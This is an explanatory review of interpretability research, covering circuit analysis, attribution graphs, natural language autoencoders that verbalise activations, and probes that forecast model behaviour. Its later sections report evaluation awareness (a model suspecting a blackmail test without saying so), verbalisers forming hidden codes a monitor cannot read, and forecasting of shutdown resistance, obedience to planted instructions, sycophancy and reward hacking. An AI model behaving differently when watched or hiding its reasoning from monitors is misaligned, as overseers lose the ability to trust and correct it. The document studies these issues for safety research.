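These networks are very unlike language models, and XOR has only four possible inputs (plus a little noise), so different explanations can easily agree on all of them. Many of the 85 circuits may also be minor variations on each other, since adding an irrelevant connection makes a new circuit. But the same problem appears in a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs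 to explain why.

### Maps that can align anything

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations. This assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions, which may not be true. Allowing curved maps would remove the assumption, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that meets five conditions:

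- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are close to true for many language models. The proof depends mostly on the second, that every input has its own activation. Given this, a flexible enough map can identify the base and source inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and write in an activation that produces that answer. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only has to supply a distinct code for each input. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

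The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used Pythia language models, the same names task as before, and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, because these models don't meet the fifth condition. In a small network trained on a pair-matching task, however, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item. The researchers attribute this to a map that wasn't flexible enough.

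Probes have a similar problem, since a large enough probe can memorise random labels. The complexity of the map that a network needs may still be informative. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. A researcher who used only the most flexible map would have missed this effect of training.

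### What would narrow the explanations down

One response, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that a network doesn't need a single explanation, as long as the one a researcher chooses predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others, so a researcher who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs still has to choose between them.

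*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the problem, which need different remedies. One is that many models fit the same data, as with probes, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps. The other is that a network can have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, and using more varied interventions helps. Preferring the simplest explanation is often not enough. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one circuit, and *Dead Salmons* gives an example where two equally simple explanations are mirror images of each other.

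The paper also recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network, which would have exposed the flexible maps immediately. Twenty randomised versions are enough to show significance at the 5% level, and many kinds of randomisation take little compute. Where several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them, or at least say that the evidence is insufficient to choose between them. This would stop readers from mistaking an arbitrary choice for a discovery, though it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

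### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). These graphs start from a single prompt, rather than from a task or a hypothesis like the methods described so far, and are meant to show how the model produced its next word. MLP layers are hard to trace through, so the researchers first train a more interpretable stand-in for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas an ordinary transcoder covers only one layer. Swapping the original model's MLP layers for the cross-layer transcoder gives the replacement model.

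The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers adjust it to match the original:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and its normalisation factors, which rescale activations. They keep both fixed.
2. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
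3. With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's tokens. These contributions are the connections in the graph.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output, and group related features by hand.

The error terms make the adjusted model's output exactly equal to the original's on that prompt, however good or bad the explanation is. If an MLP layer adds 5 points to the score for a word and the features account for 3 of them, the error term supplies the other 2, and the graph doesn't show where those came from. Without the error terms, the largest replacement model in the original work predicted the same next word as the original model about half the time.

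A replacement model could reach the right output through different steps from the original model, so the researchers test each graph by intervening on the original. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which then promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, they found features for a rhyming word before the model wrote the line ending in it. Replacing this planned word with another made the model end the line with the new word in about 70% of cases.

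These tests support the main steps of particular graphs. But the researchers chose which cases to present, and they said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph also can't show why the model attended to one token and not another, which is often the interesting part. Anthropic later extended the method to trace which features cause an attention head to attend to a token.

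A more recent method also trains a stand-in, computes attribution scores and then runs a final test on the original model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how two reasoning models judge ethical dilemmas when the user suggests that the dilemma's author is in the wrong. The suggestion reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model. The Gemma model clearly acknowledged the suggestion in as few as 4 of 500 responses, so reading its reasoning would rarely reveal the influence.

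Im and colleagues trained a small module to edit the activations halfway through each model, so that the model's word predictions changed as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They then scored each edit with integrated gradients and checked the scores by removing edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for the size of the edit alone. These correlations probably overstate how well the scores predict effects, because half of the ten edits tested in each response were the highest-scoring ones and the rest were random.

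The highest scores were often on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or on the words of the question. Patching the original models at these tokens also moved their predictions towards those for the other version of the prompt. This evidence is more important because it doesn't rely on the module. For DeepSeek, the module reproduced only 47.8% of the suggestion's effect on word predictions, so an analysis based on the module alone could have missed much of that effect.

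### Circuits and simplified models on new inputs

The three-number network shows why a circuit can fail on new inputs. In the original data, c is always 0, so a circuit containing only the number a scores 100% whichever ablation a researcher uses. No test on that data could show that c can matter, but if a new input produces the activation (−1, −1, 1), the full network outputs +1 and the circuit outputs −1.

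Evidence on whether circuits generalise in real networks is mixed. *Dead Salmons* cites work showing that circuits often don't. But Munigety found that patching only the most important head in GPT-2's names circuit restored about 102% of the model's preference on the original prompts and 96% on reworded ones. The SAE features that tracked particular names were still active on the right names in the reworded prompts, but had a much weaker effect on the answer. So a feature might still work as a detector on new inputs when it is no longer a good way to control the model. The reworded prompts posed the same task, so they were a fairly mild test of whether the circuit generalises.

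Friedman and colleagues tested simplified models more directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained transformers on tasks with clear rules, including matching nested brackets and completing code. They then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the principal components with the most variation or by grouping similar activations, and compared the simplified models' outputs with the originals'.

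The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like the training data, but less well on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than any seen in training. This makes sense for principal components, because a direction that hardly varies in the training data may be essential for other inputs. In the three-number network, c doesn't vary at all in the original data, so this kind of simplification would remove it first.

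On some new inputs, the original model was correct and the simplified one failed, so a researcher relying on the simplification would have underestimated the model. On others, the simplified model did better than the original. This second kind of error is more worrying for anyone using an explanation to decide whether a model is safe, because they would expect correct behaviour where the model fails.

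## Describing activations in ordinary language

Patching and circuit analysis usually test a hypothesis that a researcher already has, and SAE features need labels before anyone can read them. Activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe activations, produce readable sentences straight away. However, they often confabulate, making specific claims that are false or unsupported but as fluent as true ones.

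### Three designs

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt containing a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they change its own activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

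where v is the activation under study and ‖·‖ means length. The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about a system prompt that the oracle isn't given, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest ask for the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. According to the LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, about 600,000 of the examples are of this last kind.

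One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It was still usually wrong, and it had not been trained to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles gave vague answers, and confidently wrong ones when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", where the oracle recovers nearby words from the activation and paraphrases them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data designed to prevent this.

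A Predictive Concept Decoder limits what the answering model can see. In the version that Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built for Llama 3.1 8B, an encoder turns each token's activation a into

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b),

where TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, which is a lightly retrained copy of Llama, receives only a′ and a question.

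Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. Llama reads two stretches of 16 tokens, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second stretch into concepts, and the decoder uses these to predict the next 16 tokens. The loss is −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens among those 16, concepts). The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

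Because an answer depends on so few concepts, researchers can look up which ones were active. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses harmful requests, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 such requests, the active concepts included one whose label mentions legal contexts. This is weak support, because the label also mentions full stops and the concept was active on nearly every request, whether or not the decoder mentioned liability. A second case is more convincing. When Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the decoder sometimes mentioned dates and times, and earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error.

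Both designs learn partly from questions that researchers can already answer. The Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, doesn't need a question. A verbaliser V turns one activation h into a description z of a few short passages, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

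loss = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(· | h).

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because it affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement. For the open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and each description earns the reward −‖h − R(z)‖².
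3. An update makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its initial way of writing.
4. The reconstructor takes a regression step towards the true activation.

Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and without further training the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The verbaliser thus learns its vocabulary from another model's guesses. Explained variance is 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

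| Design | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Known answers and neighbouring text | An answer |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Activations, reduced to 16 concepts per token, and a question | Text that follows, then known answers | An answer and a list of concepts |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | One activation | Error of the activation rebuilt from the description | A short description |

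### A false description can rebuild the activation

Suppose a verbaliser writes "the user is angry" whenever the user is calm, and "the user is calm" whenever the user is angry. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild every activation as accurately as from true descriptions.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the verbaliser's output passes through σ and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, the round trip is

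(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

so every score based on the round trip stays the same, however misleading the text has become. The proof shows that a high score can't guarantee truth. It leaves open whether, among the NLAs that training actually produces, better scores tend to go with truer descriptions.

The initial summaries and the penalty make a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. But paraphrasing could miss a consistent swap like the one between "angry" and "calm".

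In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small models trained on invented stories and market scenes, where the truth of every claim is known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser developed false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor still used the true claims but depended much less on the false wording, which was therefore a code specific to the original pair.

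A description can identify an activation without explaining it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would barely change the score. Even when the second part affects the reconstruction, the reward depends on whether it moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false phrase can do that too.

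Two experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Dingeto took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims lowered the score noticeably when changed. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the description's gist.

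In the other experiment, as Denamganaï recounts, Zhang and Turner prepared one NLA to make implausible claims before the main training. Judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version, but its explained variance was 0.68, close to the standard version's 0.70.

### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text the model had read. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which a description attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it.

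The verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims were also true more often if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and trust a detail more if it recurs. They established these rules only for claims about the text, and a verbaliser could repeat the same mistake about the model's reasoning at every token.

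They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones. A false claim related to the text can therefore still help the reconstructor, so training may not remove all false claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated how informative the descriptions are from how true they are. In one test, a language model saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In another, a language model compared each claim with the source text. The results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released, in per cent, were:

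| Model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

In one of their examples, a description is both informative and false. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. The description correctly conveys that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it offers three wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". The ending of that name is close to "Grizzell", so it may preserve a trace of the real one. The figures for false claims may also be slightly too high, because a correct statement about the model's processing could count as unsupported if the source text doesn't confirm it.

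The descriptions do contain more than the topic. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as one where Alice lends Bob a book and one where Bob lends it to Alice. They compared the probability a language model assigned to the correct answer when it saw the text's own description and when it saw the other text's. Before reinforcement learning, the correct answer was typically about two to three times as probable with the text's own description. Within a few hundred updates, this rose to between three and eleven times.

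When they retrained NLAs for three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies used different models and judges.

Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use descriptions of a model's activations to distinguish a true account of a conversation from eight false ones, each with one or two details changed. On the scoring scale, 0% matches a reader given irrelevant evidence and 100% is a perfect reader. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers did much better when they only had to identify which conversation a description came from.

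People can learn facts about a conversation by reading it, so a verbaliser would be more valuable for facts about the model's processing. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a verbaliser reveals that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the hint had done so by running the model again without it. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of the information from them.

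### A reward for narrowing the possibilities

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Many activations can fit the same description, and a reconstructor that must give a single answer does best by pointing towards their average. If all activations H have length 1 and μ is the average of those that fit the description, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

A description that narrows the possibilities without changing their average therefore doesn't lower the error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0) and the lowest error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), also average (0, 0), so the lowest error is still 2.

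Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a description, the reconstructor can't tell which of the two is the true activation, so its estimate falls between them. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which improves the estimate, so the description is rewarded.

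In full, the noisy copy is x = ah + bε, where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. If ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, the reward is

−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ,

where λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost pure activation. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the description, this is a lower bound on how probable the description makes the true activation. In the example, "horizontal" gains about log 2, which is what halving the possibilities should be worth.

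Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models:

| Model | Method | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
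| | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false or unsupported claims and was almost as informative, but most of its claims still failed the check. The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it shows why the new reward credits more kinds of information but not why that reward should discourage invented names. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward could still favor unsupported wording.

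### Reading a suspicion the model doesn't mention

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. It matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

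Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether the readings moved the same way. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

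The first comparison was between tests and real use. The readings indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It was 4% in a sample of internal coding sessions, where the two flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations.

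Next, they steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations, adding this difference to the model's activations as it responded raised the rate of awareness, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

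All three results fit the prediction, even where the model rarely mentioned a test. Šekrst and Geld object that the results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. The readings would have changed in the same way if that state represented the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark. The grading makes this objection more serious, because it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. A model can recognise that a question looks like one from GPQA, a well-known set of science questions, without suspecting that anyone is testing it. Steering avoids part of the problem because the prompt stays the same, but it may have inserted the general idea of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation.

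Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the readings aren't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. The rate also depends on how many tokens they sample. If each description independently had a 1 in 200 chance of indicating awareness, sampling 10 descriptions per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 50 would flag about 22%. On the blackmail test, the readings showed less awareness than the model's own text did, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

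### Editing a description and turning it back into an activation

The reconstructor also allows a causal test. Researchers can edit a description, rebuild an activation from both versions, and push the model along the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, then steered the model at that one token. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect.

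Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't specify which number to choose. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

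Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested whether edits can change the next step of a model's reasoning. The model was Qwen3 1.7B, which often interrupts its own work with a paragraph beginning "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA for it and took two paragraph breaks from each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before "Wait". The last part of a description usually predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed sentence predicting either doubt or a continuation, and steered once at the break. The share of next paragraphs that began with doubt was:

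| Change at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

This is better evidence than the rhyme, because opposite edits had opposite effects and a random vector did not reproduce either main effect. It shows that the reconstructor turns English into directions that affect the model roughly as the English suggests.

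Vitenko's result doesn't show that the original descriptions were true. Vitenko inserted the same sentences each time and didn't test whether they would work without a description of the particular activation. One description correctly conveyed that the model had found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence that isn't in the solution. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about the reward experiment, where the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction.

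### Checking one claim at a time

The most convincing check on a claim is a method that doesn't use the verbaliser. In one case, Opus used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the calculator returned a result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Opus was processing the problem. Such checks take a lot of work, and Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden aims or strategic deception there may be nothing to check the descriptions against.

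One proposal is for descriptions to list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. Researchers could then edit each claim about what the activation does and rebuild the activation from the edited description. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This would expose many empty claims, but a false claim could still pass, because an edit can steer the model even if the original description was wrong. Comparing the edit's effect with that of the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation would help.

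Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. The method, called RECAP, adds a second term to the model's training:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × error of linear readouts.

The readouts have to recover chosen content from the activations, such as whether particular words occurred. This pushes the model to keep that content where a simple probe can find it. Researchers then train a new probe and use it to check the verbaliser's claims.

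In a test on Pythia 160M, the RECAP probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Dingeto then edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The edits removed about 87% of the drop in score that the lies would otherwise have caused. The RECAP probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. With 64 chosen words, the extra training raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.01 nats per token, which was indistinguishable from zero across three runs. But RECAP covers only content that someone chose before training, so it can't check a claim about a motive that nobody included.

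## Forecasting what a model will do next from its activations

A forecast of a model's behaviour is easier to check than a description of its motives, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. The forecast uses activations from one point in a text to predict the model's next few tokens, its next step or action, or its eventual answer.

Researchers started by predicting tokens. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which shows how a model's next-token prediction develops by decoding it from earlier layers as well as the last. The same year, Pal and colleagues' Future Lens predicted tokens beyond the next one from a single activation.

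Predictions of exact words from activations quickly get worse further ahead in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes on ordinary text got worse with every extra token and, at eight tokens ahead, did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning in a model adapted to the task. A predictor's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

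Broader outcomes are easier to predict further ahead, because many wordings lead to the same outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from activations whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, probes could decode the eventual answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a monitor reading the text could identify it. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor gained information at similar rates.

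### What a sound test needs

A convincing test of a forecast has five parts:

1. Read the activations before the behaviour occurs. Otherwise the probe may only be detecting behaviour that is already in the text.
2. Estimate the behaviour's true probability by running the model many times from the same point, since one run shows only one outcome.
3. Hold out whole kinds of prompt, so that the forecaster can't succeed by recognising a familiar template.
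4. Compare the forecaster with one that sees only the text.
5. Score calibration as well as accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and accuracy. If pᵢ is the forecast for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

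and lower is better. Suppose a model refuses prompt A in 80% of runs and prompt B in 20%. Binarised accuracy is the share of prompts for which the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of 0.5. Over many runs, four forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecasts for A and B | Binarised accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.200 |
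| 0.55 and 0.45 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.2225 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Accuracy and AUROC can't separate the top three rows, although the second forecaster is overconfident and the third is too timid. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the model's own randomness, so even a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 here. The second is the forecaster's error. Researchers can separate the two by running the model repeatedly to estimate q.

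Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, came close to this standard. They built 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail could lower the probability that Qwen 2.5 7B gave the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They could read this probability directly from the model's output, without repeated runs.

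A linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, predicted which families were sensitive. Testing on one whole family at a time, Mishra and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.204, compared with a Brier score of about 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt did worse, with an AUROC of 0.651. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its next token came closer to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.727 and a Brier score of 0.214, and Mishra and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

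Held-out families can also contain kinds of problem that the probe saw in training. On 15 new families, a probe scored 0.820 overall but 0.667 to 0.6875 among families with the same type of irrelevant detail. Sensitivity had ranged from 34% to 100% across types, so part of the overall score probably came from detecting the type.

### Forecasting refusal and flattery

A refusal has no single wording, so researchers can't read its probability off the model's output. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, estimated such probabilities for four reasoning models and six behaviours. Three behaviours were choices in multiple-choice questions, such as preferring a smaller reward now or resisting shutdown. The others were refusing harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in a text, and siding with users who were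 in the wrong. For each prompt, the procedure was:

1. Sample 10 responses.
2. Cut each response after every sentence and have the model finish it again, usually 10 times.
3. Record the share of these completions that show the behaviour.
4. Train a linear probe to predict that share from a middle-layer activation at the end of the sentence.

Binarised accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour and reached 91% for refusal. The average error in the predicted probability was typically 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviours and 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. Some of this error comes from the labels, which are estimated from only 10 completions. If the true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecast will still differ from the observed share by about 0.12 on average.

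Kortukov and colleagues compared the probes with two weak baselines, random guessing and always predicting the dataset's mean, and the probes had lower average error in every setting. But an accuracy of 70% can be unimpressive when a behaviour is rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its ordinary responses. That option can therefore be the more likely one on at most about 15% of prompts, so always predicting that the model won't favour it would be right at least 85% of the time.

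They also had no text-only predictor. The main scores include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. The test prompts were new but came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The result therefore shows that activations carry information about later behaviour, but not how much of that information a good reader could have got from the text.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on final answers, as researchers often do to find steering directions. These probes forecast behaviour poorly from early in the reasoning and improved towards the end. They conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. Distribution shift could also explain the failure, since the probes had never seen activations from the middle of the reasoning. Under either explanation, a probe that detects a behaviour may not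 forecast it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) found something similar in agents trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. A stronger internal signal of such exploitation didn't reliably mean a riskier next action, and adding the model's uncertainty and the context improved the estimate.

They then used the forecasts for steering. At each step, the model writes 10 candidate sentences, a small neural-network probe scores them, and the model continues from the one with the highest or lowest forecast. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this lowered the rate of siding with the user from 69.7% to 13.8% or raised it to 93.9%, though 8% and 15% of those responses, respectively, broke the required format. Almost no responses did so in most other tests. Pushing activations along a direction sometimes steered more strongly, but it often damaged the writing, and for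 three behaviours in gpt-oss-20b it ruined almost every response.

Choosing sentences by the forecasts changes what happens later, which is good evidence that the forecasts are informative. But it isn't evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects, because the method never changes an activation and a predictor that scored the candidate sentences as text might also work.

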